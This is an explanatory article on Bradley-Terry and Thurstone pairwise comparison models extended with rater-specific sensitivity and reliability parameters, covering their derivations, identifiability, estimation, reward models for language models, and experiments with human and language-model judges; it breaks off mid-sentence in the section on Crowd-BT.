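# Bradley-Terry and Thurstone preference models with rater-specific noise and bias

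## Pairwise comparisons, latent utility and noise

Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models are statistical models of choices between two items. Both give every item a hidden number, its utility, and treat a choice as a noisy reading of which item has the larger utility. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model*, list applications from chess, wine tasting and journal citations to the development of large language models, which uses judgements about pairs of answers as a training signal. The basic models do not account for who made each comparison. Extended models add parameters for the rater, the person or AI judge making the comparison. Raters may differ in how noisy their choices are, in their bias towards a position or style, and in what they consider good.

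The data are a list of pairs with a winner for each. Comparisons avoid a difficulty with marks out of ten. Tsukida and Gupta (2011) point out in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* that one person's 3 may not mean what another person's 3 means, and that it is hard to say how bad an item must be to earn a 1. However, each comparison shows only which item the rater preferred, so the distance between items has to be estimated from the pattern of many answers. If seven raters in ten prefer one essay to another, the essays are presumably further apart than if the vote had been five to five, but how much further depends on a model of the noise.

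### Thurstone's law of comparative judgment

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed such a model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). An observer who compares the same two weights on different occasions does not always give the same answer, so Thurstone reasoned that the impression an item makes must fluctuate. He called the impression on a given occasion a discriminal process, and its standard deviation over many occasions the item's discriminal dispersion. An ambiguous specimen of handwriting, for example, has a large discriminal dispersion. In each comparison, both items make an impression on the observer, who chooses the item that made the larger one.

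Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, write the impression of item i as z_i = s_i + ε_i, where s_i is the utility and ε_i the noise. Item i wins when z_i − z_j is positive. If both noises are normal with mean zero, their difference is normal too, so z_i − z_j has mean s_i − s_j and variance

v = σ_i² + σ_j² − 2rσ_iσ_j

where σ_i and σ_j are the two dispersions and r is the correlation between the two noises. The chance that a normal variable with this mean and variance exceeds zero is

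P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j)/√v)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given point. The difference s_i − s_j is the gap. Thurstone wrote the relation the other way round, with the gap equal to √v times the normal score of the observed share of wins, so that an experimenter could read distances off a table of proportions.

In this general form the law has too many unknowns. If every pair may have its own correlation, each new proportion brings a new unknown with it. Thurstone therefore set out five cases. Case I is a single observer who judges every pair many times, with one correlation for all pairs; n items then leave 2n − 1 unknowns against n(n − 1)/2 proportions, and five items are the fewest that will do. Case II carries the same equation over to a group whose members each judge every pair once. In Case III the correlation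 is zero, and in Case IV the dispersions are also nearly equal, which makes the equation linear. Case V, now the most popular, has equal dispersions throughout. With the noise on each item at standard deviation 1, the variance v is 2 and the formula becomes

P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j)/√2)

He thought Case V suitable for rather coarse scaling, and warned against assuming equal dispersions without an experimental test.

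### The Bradley-Terry model

Replacing the normal noise with Gumbel noise gives the Bradley-Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo published for chess in the late 1920s and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered in 1952. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws. In its standard form, the noise falls below x with probability exp(−e^(−x)).

The derivation is short. Write w_i for e^(s_i). The impression of item j falls below x with probability exp(−w_j e^(−x)), and the impression of item i has density w_i e^(−x) exp(−w_i e^(−x)) at x. Item i wins if its impression lands at some x and the impression of j falls below that x. Multiplying the two expressions and summing over all x gives

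P(i beats j) = ∫ w_i e^(−x) exp(−(w_i + w_j) e^(−x)) dx

The substitution t = e^(−x) turns this into the integral of w_i exp(−(w_i + w_j)t) over positive t, which equals w_i/(w_i + w_j). Dividing top and bottom by w_i gives the usual form:

P(i beats j) = 1/(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j)))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function, which makes odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at odds of 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1, a probability of 0.857. Under Thurstone's Case V, the same two starting probabilities give A a 0.865 probability of beating C.

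Both choices of noise have a psychological explanation, which Hamilton and colleagues trace to Thompson and Singh, who in 1967 described a sensation as the result of many small stimuli. If the sensation is the average of the stimuli, its distribution tends to a normal, which gives Thurstone's model. If it is the strongest stimulus, its distribution tends to a Gumbel for most familiar distributions of the stimuli, which gives the Bradley-Terry model.

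At a gap of 1, Bradley-Terry gives the better item a 0.731 chance of winning, while Case V with unit noise on each item gives it 0.760. Most of this discrepancy comes from the units. The difference of two standard Gumbel noises has a standard deviation of about 1.81, against 1.41 for two standard normal ones, so a gap of 1 is smaller relative to the noise in Bradley-Terry. A Bradley-Terry gap of 1.15 gives 0.760. Multiplying every Bradley-Terry gap by 1.2 brings the whole curve to within 0.01 of the Case V curve.

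| Gap | Bradley-Terry | Case V | Bradley-Terry, gap × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.760 | 0.769 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.921 | 0.917 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.983 | 0.973 |

A discrepancy of 0.01 is about the sampling error of a proportion after 2,500 comparisons of one pair, and few datasets have close to that many. The curves differ mainly in the tails, where the logistic is fatter. When the noise variances are matched, as in Tsukida and Gupta, a 99% majority corresponds to a utility gap of 2.53 under Bradley-Terry and 2.33 under Thurstone, so the choice of model can matter for items that almost always win.

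Both models make a much stronger assumption, that a single utility for each item determines all the pairwise probabilities. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities in general, but their utilities have only n − 1 free values, so ten items have 45 probabilities and nine free values. With either kind of noise, no set of utilities can produce a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, where each option usually beats one rival and usually loses to the other.

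### What comparisons leave open

The formulas depend only on the gap between the two utilities, so adding 5 to every utility leaves every probability unchanged. Comparisons can therefore show that one answer is better than another, but not that either is good.

The unit of utility is also arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities and all noise by 3 triples every impression but never changes the winner. The modeller sets the unit by fixing the size of the noise, as in the standard Gumbel or standard normal distribution. A utility gap of 1 then equals one unit of noise. Tsukida and Gupta compare utilities to temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, where the zero and the size of a degree are conventions. The choice of unit needs more care when raters differ in how noisy they are.

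To estimate the utilities, statisticians usually maximise the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed answers under given utilities. If the comparisons are independent, its logarithm under Bradley-Terry is a sum with one term for each comparison:

log-likelihood = Σ log(1/(1 + e^(−(s_winner − s_loser))))

For the two essays with a seven-to-three vote, the likelihood is highest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which corresponds to a utility gap of ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

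A parameter is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value, meaning that no two values give the same probabilities for every comparison in the design. Utilities are not identified on their own, because adding the same constant to all of them leaves every probability unchanged, so they are usually required to sum to zero. This constraint is enough only if the comparison graph is connected. The graph has a dot for each item and a line between any two items that some rater has compared, and it is connected if a path of lines leads from every dot to every other. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but compare no item in one pair with an item in the other, the utilities of C and D can be raised together by any amount without changing any probability. Hunter (2004) notes in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* that there is then no basis for rating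 the members of one group against those of the other.

Even if the comparison graph is connected, a finite sample may not give a finite estimate. If one group of items wins every comparison with the rest, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap between the groups grows, so it has no maximum. This happens because there is too little data, since with any finite gap an upset will eventually occur if enough comparisons are made. A common remedy is to add a penalty that pulls the utilities towards zero.

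### Reward models as Bradley-Terry regression

A reward model is a network that developers train on comparisons to give each response to a prompt a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then train a language model to produce responses that score well. The formula is Bradley-Terry with the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x in place of a separate utility for each item:

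P(y₁ beats y₂) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) compares reward modeling with the public leaderboards that rank whole chatbots. One leaderboard had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is ample for the classical method. Preference datasets for reward models typically have N/2 comparisons for N responses, with each response appearing in exactly one comparison. The comparison graph therefore consists of disconnected pairs. With only one label per pair, the classical estimate of the utility gap within each pair would diverge to infinity.

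Regression on features makes the method workable. In 1973 Springall made utility a linear function of measured characteristics, so the model becomes a logistic regression on the difference between two items' characteristics. Reward models do the same with a neural network and a text's embedding, which is its numerical representation. Responses that were never compared with each other now share parameters, and the model can score a response that no rater has seen. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero as data accumulate, provided that the true reward is a sufficiently smooth function of the embedding. This smoothness condition replaces the classical model's requirement that the comparisons form a connected graph. It must also determine how scores compare across prompts, because when both responses always answer the same prompt, adding a constant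 to every score for that prompt leaves the likelihood unchanged.

Most pairs get a single label. *MultiPref* is an exception, with four annotations for each of its 10,461 comparisons, from a pool of 227 people. *ResponseRank* (2025) keeps only one of the four annotations per comparison, chosen at random, for training "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another dataset in which most comparisons had one labeller and a small subset had several. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four datasets with several annotators for each comparison, including *HelpSteer2* and *HelpSteer3*.

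### Two sources of randomness

A probability of 0.731 that the first response is preferred can describe two different populations. Each rater might choose the first response with probability 0.731, or 73.1% of raters might always choose it while the rest always choose the second. The two populations look the same in a dataset with one label per pair, each from a rater drawn at random.

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from assumptions that describe the population of fixed raters. Each response has a definite utility. Each rater adds a personal bias to each response's utility and always picks the response with the larger total. Across raters, the difference between the biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution, which holds if the biases are independent Gumbel draws. Under these assumptions, the only chance event is which rater gets the pair. Sun and colleagues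 add that the same formula follows from fixed scores and a random comparison, which describes the population of waverers.

The utility s_i means different things in the two derivations. If raters waver around a common utility, s_i is that shared utility and the noise is error. If each rater's preferences are fixed, s_i is a kind of centre of the population, and the formula treats individual raters' settled preferences as noise. Independence is also a less plausible assumption for fixed raters. Someone who likes long answers will favour them on every prompt, so their biases are not independent across prompts, and it is more natural to describe them as disagreement over what is good than as noise.

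Thurstone's Case I concerns one observer whose judgments fluctuate, and Case II concerns a group of people who each judge once. He thought the step from one to the other was safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of a specimen. A year later, in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone put this step to a hard test with a deliberately mixed group of 239 Chicago undergraduates. For all 210 pairs of 21 nationalities, he asked which one they would rather associate with. Case V reproduced the observed proportions with an average error of 0.03. The error was largest for Jews, at 0.06. About 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the others, so he suspected that attitudes toward Jews formed two clusters instead of one bell curve.

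He took the small average error as a success for the law, and the law did describe the group well. But the small error is not evidence that the students were uncertain, because students whose tastes were fixed but differed from one another could have produced the same table. His 21 repeated pairs, as he reported them, don't settle the matter either. The group's proportions moved by only 0.019 on average between the first and second time the students were asked, but individual changes of mind in opposite directions cancel in a proportion.

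Repeated answers from the same rater distinguish the two populations. When the probability of preferring one item is 0.731, a waverer who has forgotten the first answer repeats it with probability 0.731² + 0.269², or 0.607, while a fixed rater always repeats it. Two different raters agree with probability 0.607 in both populations, so extra raters on the same pair cannot distinguish the populations by themselves. Triples of items can help where repeats are missing. A fixed rater with a utility for each item never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, while a waverer with fresh noise at each comparison produces a cycle a quarter of the time when the three items are equally good.

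The available repeat judgments show that people often change their answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better, as expected if noise matters most when the responses are close in utility. If all the pairs had been alike, 68% would correspond to raters giving their more usual answer four times in five. The sample is small, and switching to "about the same" counted as a failure to repeat, but raters with perfectly fixed preferences could not produce these figures. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports routine inconsistency on a larger scale, in two datasets where people gave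 numerical scores. The typical annotator often scored similar prompts and responses at least 15 points apart. This is weaker evidence of noise, since similar items are not identical and some of the differences may be deliberate.

Raters are somewhat inconsistent in their own judgments, and results from Thurstone's students suggest that they also disagree with one another. In standard reward-model data, each response appears in only one comparison, so no pair is judged twice and no three responses are all compared with each other. That leaves the rater's identity to help tell inconsistency from disagreement, which is useful when the same person has judged many pairs.

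## Raters who differ in how noisy they are

The simplest way to use a rater's identity is to let the amount of noise differ from one rater to the next. Jin and colleagues call the result the heterogeneous Thurstone model. All raters share one utility for each item, but rater k's impression of item i is

z_i = s_i + ε_i/γ_k

The positive number γ_k is the rater's sensitivity. A high sensitivity shrinks the noise and a low one magnifies it. The larger impression still wins, so

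P(k prefers i to j) = F(γ_k(s_i − s_j))

where F is the cumulative distribution of the difference between the two noises. Gumbel noise gives the logistic version,

P(k prefers i to j) = 1/(1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

and normal noise gives Φ(γ_k(s_i − s_j)/√2), which extends Thurstone's Case V. If every sensitivity is 1, both versions reduce to the models without raters. Some papers work with the inverse, 1/γ_k, which is the rater's temperature and is high for a noisy rater.

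In the logistic version, at a gap of 1, a rater picks the better item with probability 0.622 at sensitivity 0.5, 0.731 at sensitivity 1, and 0.881 at sensitivity 2. Sensitivity multiplies every gap, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry rater would reach 0.881 only at a gap of 2. A rater with sensitivity near zero chooses almost at random, but any rater with positive sensitivity still picks the better item more often than the worse one. The model therefore treats all disagreement between raters as noise.

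### The information in one answer

Suppose that the sensitivities are known and the gap Δ between two items is not. Let y be 1 if the rater prefers the first item and 0 otherwise, and let p be the logistic probability of a 1. The log-likelihood of the answer is y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to the gap is

γ(y − p)

This derivative has mean zero, and its variance, γ²p(1 − p), is the Fisher information of the answer. After n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nγ²p(1 − p)), so more information per answer gives a more precise estimate.

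Information also determines how much each rater counts. Suppose rater k judges the pair n_k times and prefers the first item in a share ȳ_k of them. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the derivatives sum to zero:

Σ n_k γ_k(ȳ_k − p_k) = 0

Taken alone, rater k's answers would give an estimate Δ_k, the gap at which the predicted probability equals ȳ_k. The slope of the logistic curve with respect to the gap is γ_k p_k(1 − p_k), so ȳ_k − p_k is approximately γ_k p_k(1 − p_k)(Δ_k − Δ). Substituting this and solving for Δ gives

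Δ ≈ Σ n_k I_k Δ_k / Σ n_k I_k, where I_k = γ_k² p_k(1 − p_k)

The joint estimate is an average of the raters' separate estimates, each weighted by the information in that rater's answers. When two items are nearly equal in utility, p is close to one half, and the information in one answer from a rater with sensitivity γ is close to γ²/4. One answer from a rater with sensitivity 2 then counts as much as sixteen from a rater with sensitivity 0.5.

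| Sensitivity | P(better item), gap 1 | Information, gap 1 | P(better item), gap 3 | Information, gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.059 | 0.818 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.420 | 0.998 | 0.010 |

At a gap of 1, the sharp rater's advantage has fallen to a factor of seven, and at a gap of 3, each answer from the noisy rater carries almost four times as much information as one from the sharp rater. The sharp rater picks the better item 99.8% of the time at a gap of 3 and 99.97% of the time at a gap of 4, so these answers hardly distinguish the two gaps. The noisy rater's probability of picking the better item rises from 81.8% at a gap of 3 to 88.1% at a gap of 4. Estimating a gap of 3 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 107 answers from the noisy rater and about 405 from the sharp one. The most informative sensitivity, found by maximising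 γ²p(1 − p) over γ, is about 2.4 divided by the gap. At that sensitivity, the rater picks the better item 92% of the time.

This applies to estimating the size of the gap. The sharp rater still identifies the better item much more reliably, with a 0.002 probability of error on a single answer, compared with 0.18 for the noisy rater.

### What comparisons can identify

Only the product γ_k(s_i − s_j) enters the formula, so doubling every utility and halving every sensitivity leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, prove that the probabilities determine the utilities and sensitivities up to this change of scale and the usual shift of all utilities by a constant. Their raters are language models that judge the answers of other language models.

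The theorem requires that the utilities are not all equal. Suppose that two sets of parameters, (s, γ) and (s′, γ′), give the same probability for every rater and every pair. Then there are constants a ≠ 0 and b such that s′_i = a s_i + b for every item and γ′_k = γ_k/a for every rater.

The proof takes a few lines. Since F is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply equal products:

γ_k(s_i − s_j) = γ′_k(s′_i − s′_j)

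Dividing by γ′_k and writing a_k for γ_k/γ′_k gives

s′_i − s′_j = a_k(s_i − s_j)

The left side does not depend on the rater, so for a pair with unequal utilities, every a_k must equal a common value a. Holding j fixed then gives s′_i = a s_i + b, with b = s′_j − a s_j, and the definition of a_k gives γ′_k = γ_k/a. Conversely, any such change cancels in the product. The proof requires only that F is increasing, so it also covers normal noise. It fails if all utilities are equal, because both answers are then equally likely at any sensitivity.

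The constant a can be negative, which reverses the ranking and changes the sign of every sensitivity, but the data look the same. Xu and colleagues rule this out by requiring positive sensitivities. Jin and colleagues allow negative ones, for raters who answer in reverse, and choose the direction by starting their search with every sensitivity at 1. This amounts to assuming that most raters are trustworthy.

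Xu and colleagues fixed the remaining scale by setting the geometric mean of the sensitivities to 1. Each sensitivity is therefore relative to the panel, and only ratios of sensitivities are comparable between panels. In one panel of eight judges, they estimated a sensitivity of 3.511 for the model kimi-k2-thinking-turbo and 0.046 for a distilled DeepSeek model, whose judgments were close to guessing. Dropping the DeepSeek model and rescaling the other seven would lower kimi-k2-thinking-turbo's sensitivity to 2.26, even though nothing about that judge would have changed.

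The theorem also assumes that every rater's probability is available for every pair. In practice, raters need not judge every pair, but their comparisons have to overlap. Suppose one rater judges only A against B and another judges only B against C. Even unlimited answers would determine only the products γ₁(s_A − s_B) and γ₂(s_B − s_C), and a wide gap judged by a noisy rater can give the same product as a narrow gap judged by a precise one. Typical data for reward models resemble this case, since each response appears in a single pair. If each response had its own free utility, rescaling the gaps could offset any change in a rater's sensitivity. One rater's answers are relevant to another's only through the parameters that a reward model shares across responses.

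In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) use BT-σ, the logistic version of the model with temperatures σ_k = 1/γ_k. They write that σ_k is meaningful only when there are several judges who answer with probabilities, which appears to contradict the theorem. The theorem also implies that several judges are necessary, since a lone rater's sensitivity is a common scale that merges into the utilities. Whether the judges must give probabilities depends on how their yes-or-no answers arise. If the answers are random draws, their frequencies reveal the probabilities. For example, if two raters prefer the same item in a pair 0.622 and 0.881 of the time, their log-odds are 0.5 and 2, so the second rater is four times as sensitive as the first.

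Qian and colleagues instead produce yes-or-no answers by rounding each judge's probability to 0 or 1. Rounding turns both 0.622 and 0.881 into 1, so judges who followed the model exactly would all give the same answers, whatever their sensitivity. Actual judges also contradict themselves and one another, which leaves some differences between them to estimate even after rounding. Qian and colleagues fitted a version of BT-σ to rounded answers, and it agreed better with human scores than the same model without judge parameters on all eight quality measures in their two main datasets.

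### Estimation

The log-likelihood is the sum of log F(γ_k(s_winner − s_loser)) over all answers. Jin and colleagues show that, for Gumbel, normal and many other kinds of noise, the negative log-likelihood is convex in the utilities when the sensitivities are fixed, and convex in the sensitivities when the utilities are fixed. It is not convex in both together. For example, suppose that one pair is fitted best when the utility gap times the sensitivity is 4. A gap of 1 with sensitivity 4 and a gap of 4 with sensitivity 1 both give this product. Halfway between them, the gap and the sensitivity are both 2.5, and their product, 6.25, fits worse. The negative log-likelihood is therefore higher at the halfway point than at either of the other two, which is impossible for a convex function.

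The usual remedy is to alternate between the two blocks:

1. Start with equal utilities and every sensitivity at 1.
2. For each answer, compute the residual y − p, the difference between the answer and its predicted probability.
3. Move the utility of the first item up by a small step proportional to γ_k(y − p), and the utility of the second item down by the same amount.
4. Subtract the mean from all utilities, so that they again sum to zero.
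5. Move each rater's sensitivity by a small step proportional to the sum of (s_i − s_j)(y − p) over that rater's answers.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the values settle.

Jin and colleagues prove that this procedure converges quickly to near the true values if it starts close enough to them, but they have no method guaranteed to find such a start. With n items, m raters and k answers per rater, the remaining squared error is of the order n² log(mn²)/(mk), so doubling the number of answers per rater roughly halves it. Xu and colleagues update the logarithm of each rater's sensitivity instead of the sensitivity itself, which keeps every sensitivity positive.

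A rater's sensitivity can be hard to estimate from a small sample. If all of a rater's answers agree with the fitted ranking, which can easily happen with only twenty answers, the likelihood keeps rising with that rater's sensitivity and has no maximum. Very low sensitivity can also be a problem. Xu and colleagues had to leave one judge out of their confidence intervals because its estimated sensitivity was near zero, which made the calculation unstable.

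A Bayesian method avoids infinite estimates by adding a prior distribution for each parameter. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2026) does this with a different rater parameter, a quality q between 0 and 1. The rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with probability q and otherwise picks one of the two items at random. When one item is much better than the other, low quality does more harm than low sensitivity, because a rater with low sensitivity still almost always picks the better item, while a rater with low quality still often picks at random.

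They fit the model by expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating hidden facts about the data and refitting the parameters. The hidden fact here is whether an answer was informed or a guess. If the Bradley-Terry model gives the observed answer probability p, the chance that it was informed is

qp/(qp + (1 − q)/2)

For a rater with quality 0.8, the chance that an answer was informed is 0.88 if the rater chose an item with a 0.881 chance of winning, and 0.49 if the rater chose its opponent. The rater's new quality is the average of these chances over all the rater's answers, adjusted by the prior. The new utilities come from a Bradley-Terry update that weights each answer by its chance of being informed. Both updates are explicit formulas. No round can lower the posterior probability of the parameters, but the method may stop at a point that is not the overall maximum.

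### The cost of pooling unequal raters

A pooled fit ignores which rater made each comparison. Suppose that half of the answers on every pair come from a rater with sensitivity 0.5 and half from a rater with sensitivity 2. At a true gap of 1, the better item wins 75.2% of comparisons, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model estimates a gap of 1.11. At a true gap of 3, it wins 90.8%, and the estimate is 2.28. The pooled fit keeps the items in the right order but makes the large gap about twice the small one, when it is actually three times as large. More data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

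If raters of different sensitivity judge different pairs, a pooled fit can even rank items in the wrong order. Suppose A's true score is 2 above C's and B's is 1 above C's. If only the noisy rater compares A with C, A wins 73.1% of the time, and if only the sharp rater compares B with C, B wins 88.1%. A pooled fit to only these comparisons ranks B above A.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, state that when raters differ in sensitivity, the pooled estimate generally converges to values other than the true utilities. They also prove that, under standard conditions, a model with rater sensitivities estimates utilities with lower variance in large samples than the pooled model does. The variances are comparable only if both fits use the same unit, because shrinking all the utilities also shrinks their variance.

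Xu and colleagues tested confidence intervals in simulations ranging from 10 items and 5 raters to 100 items and 20 raters. For each setting they generated 500 datasets with unequal sensitivities and computed 95% intervals, which should contain the true utility in 95% of datasets. The intervals from the model with sensitivities did so at every sample size. The pooled intervals contained the true utility less than 95% of the time, and they did worse as the number of comparisons grew because they narrowed around the wrong values.

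Part of this shortfall may only reflect a difference in units. The simulation's true utilities are on a scale where the sensitivities have a geometric mean of 1, while the pooled fit multiplies small gaps by roughly the sensitivities' arithmetic mean, which is larger. Rescaling would correct that part, but no single scale factor turns 1.11 and 2.28 into 1 and 3.

The same issue weakens a claim about precision. On a dataset of 45 language models and 18 judges, Xu and colleagues report an average interval width of 0.185 with sensitivities and 0.211 without, and take this as a gain in efficiency. But the scores are also closer together with sensitivities, spanning 1.84 from best to worst, compared with 2.21 without. The average width is therefore 10.1% of the span with sensitivities and 9.5% without, so the intervals did not become narrower relative to the differences between scores.

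### Experiments with human raters

The usual measure of success is Kendall's tau, which takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs, so identical rankings score 1.

Jin and colleagues first simulated nine raters who compared 20 items, with about 76 answers each. When three raters had sensitivity 10 and six had sensitivity 0.25, the pooled fit had a tau of 0.712 with the true ranking, and the model with rater sensitivities had 0.882. When all nine had sensitivity 2.5, the extra parameters had no rater differences to capture and the pooled fit was slightly better, at 0.820 against 0.807.

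They then used two crowdsourced datasets with known answers. In one, 624 workers made 12,728 comparisons of the reading difficulty of 490 English passages. Tau rose from 0.347 for the pooled fit to 0.376 with sensitivities. CrowdBT, an older model in which each worker reverses some answers, reached 0.374, so nearly all of the gain comes from distinguishing between workers rather than from the form of the noise. Xie and colleagues reran the comparison on the same data and found 0.340 for the pooled fit and 0.375 with sensitivities.

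For the other dataset, 199 workers each answered 16 questions about which of two countries has more people, drawn from a set of 15 countries. The pooled fit put 92 of the 105 pairs of countries in the right order (tau 0.752), and the model with sensitivities put 94 in the right order (tau 0.790). Jin and colleagues report each method's best result over several strengths of regularisation, and they could identify the best result only because they knew the true answers.

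The study by Aczel and colleagues shows a larger benefit, though mainly for the top of the ranking. Online raters compared images from 28 compression methods. The researchers resampled the raters at random 10,000 times and checked how often the winner matched that of an official contest. With all raters included, their method found the same winner in 99.3% of resamples, compared with 75.3% for a Bayesian Bradley-Terry model without rater quality. With only raters who had passed tests of eyesight and display quality, the figures were 99.9% and 98.9%. The average tau with the official ranking barely differed between the two methods, and was 0.921 for both with all raters included. Two of the three researchers worked for the company that paid for the data collection and sells this kind of evaluation.

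Estimating rater parameters requires enough answers from each rater. Aczel and colleagues found that a model with these parameters did no better than one without them when there were few raters or few answers from each. In Xu and colleagues' data, spreading a small number of comparisons over more raters could make the ranking worse, and adding raters reliably helped only when there were many comparisons.

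### Experiments with language models as judges

Xu and colleagues had ten language models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on anonymous chatbots. They compared the resulting rankings of 20 chatbots with a Bradley-Terry ranking from human votes, using Spearman's correlation (the ordinary correlation between ranks). It was 0.9955 when each judge had its own sensitivity and 0.9699 for the pooled fit. The squared rank differences therefore sum to 6 and 40 respectively, and three swaps of neighbouring chatbots would account for the 6.

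The ranking with sensitivities also put GPT-4 first instead of third, which matched general opinion at the time. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, with intervals about 0.4 wide, so this is weak evidence that GPT-4 was better than the runner-up.

The items in this experiment are whole chatbots, and each pair is compared on many prompts. Xu and colleagues ran the judges with random sampling switched off, so a judge would normally repeat its answer to the same question. Sensitivity therefore describes how regularly a judge prefers the better chatbot from prompt to prompt. A judge whose preferences vary for good reason, because one chatbot is better at code and another at poetry, also looks noisy. Xu and colleagues partly address this with an extension in which sensitivity depends on the length of the question.

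Another test combined two judges chosen as strong with six considered weaker. Without any human labels, the model gave the two strong judges the highest sensitivities, 3.511 and 2.914, though one of the other six was close at 2.844. Modelling sensitivity raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921, but the reference ranking came from fitting a model with sensitivities to the full data, which favours that method.

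Qian and colleagues tested BT-σ on SummEval, which has 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and Topical-Chat, which has 60 dialogues with six candidate replies each. Eight language models, each with at most about nine billion parameters, compared every pair. Each answer was a probability, computed from the model's output probabilities and averaged over both orders of presentation. The researchers measured the Spearman correlation with human scores within each article or dialogue.

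| Dataset and quality | Pooled fit | BT-σ |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval: coherence | 0.539 | 0.574 |
| SummEval: consistency | 0.479 | 0.475 |
| SummEval: fluency | 0.427 | 0.430 |
| SummEval: relevance | 0.531 | 0.542 |
| Topical-Chat: coherence | 0.601 | 0.590 |
| Topical-Chat: continuity | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Topical-Chat: engagingness | 0.619 | 0.635 |
| Topical-Chat: naturalness | 0.582 | 0.606 |

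BT-σ improved six of the eight correlations and lowered two. Its average on SummEval was 0.505, slightly above the 0.502 that Qian and colleagues obtained by fitting each judge's temperature to human scores, so setting the weights did not require human labels. The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, averaged 0.504, so the weighted panel did about as well as its best member. This is useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best, but it does not show that the other seven added much.

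### Agreement with the fitted ranking

A rater's estimated sensitivity, γ_k, reflects how closely their choices follow the fitted utilities, not whether those choices are right. At the maximum-likelihood estimate, the sum of (s_i − s_j)(y − p) over the rater's answers is zero. The estimate therefore rises when the rater chooses the item with the higher fitted utility more often than predicted, and pairs with wide utility gaps count most. Xu and colleagues accordingly warn against reading γ_k "as a measure of objective correctness".

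Qian and colleagues counted each judge's preference cycles among three items. Across the eight judges on SummEval, sensitivity (1/σ_k) had a correlation of 0.90 with freedom from cycles and 0.72 with agreement with human scores. On Topical-Chat the correlations were 0.93 and 0.67. These numbers are rough with only eight judges, but on both datasets sensitivity follows a judge's consistency more closely than its agreement with people. Judges who share an error can be consistent and agree with one another, and the model then gives them higher sensitivity estimates.

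Qian and colleagues suggest that BT-σ can also give more weight to a consistent minority that disagrees with the other judges. This can happen if the majority is so noisy that the minority largely determines the ranking. A dissenter's consistency does not help against a consistent majority. Suppose that the rest of the panel has fixed the utilities of A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, and that one rater always answers according to the order B, D, A, C, so never changes an answer or produces a cycle. The utility gaps add up to 5 for the pairs on which this rater agrees with the panel, and also to 5 for the pairs on which they disagree. The rater's maximum-likelihood sensitivity is therefore exactly zero, the same value that the model would give to someone who tossed a coin for every answer.

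## Raters who answer at random or in reverse

A rater with low sensitivity makes most of their mistakes on close comparisons and still gets the easy ones right. Other raters fail on easy comparisons too, because they click without reading or have misunderstood the question. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) proposed the Crowd-BT model for such raters. It gives every rater an error rate, as Dawid and Skene had done earlier for categorical labels.

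In Crowd-BT, an answer arises in two steps. Items i and j first meet in an ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison, which i wins with probability σ(s_i − s_j), where σ is the logistic function. The rater then reports the result with probability η_k and reports the opposite with probability 1 − η_k. Adding the two ways of arriving at an answer for i gives

P(k prefers i to j) = η_k σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) σ(s_j − s_i)

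The parameter η_k is the rater's reliability. A perfect rater has a reliability of 1 and follows Bradley-Terry, so even this rater sometimes picks the worse item. At a reliability of 0.5, the rater picks either item with probability one half, whatever their utilities, and the answers don't affect the fit. Chen and colleagues call such raters spammers, meaning people or bots that answer at random to collect their pay quickly. A rater with a reliability near 0 answers in reverse, and may be malicious or choosing the easier text when the question asks for the harder one. At exactly 0, an answer for i counts the same as a perfect rater's answer for j, so the rater's answers are as informative as a perfect rater's.

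The formula can also be written as

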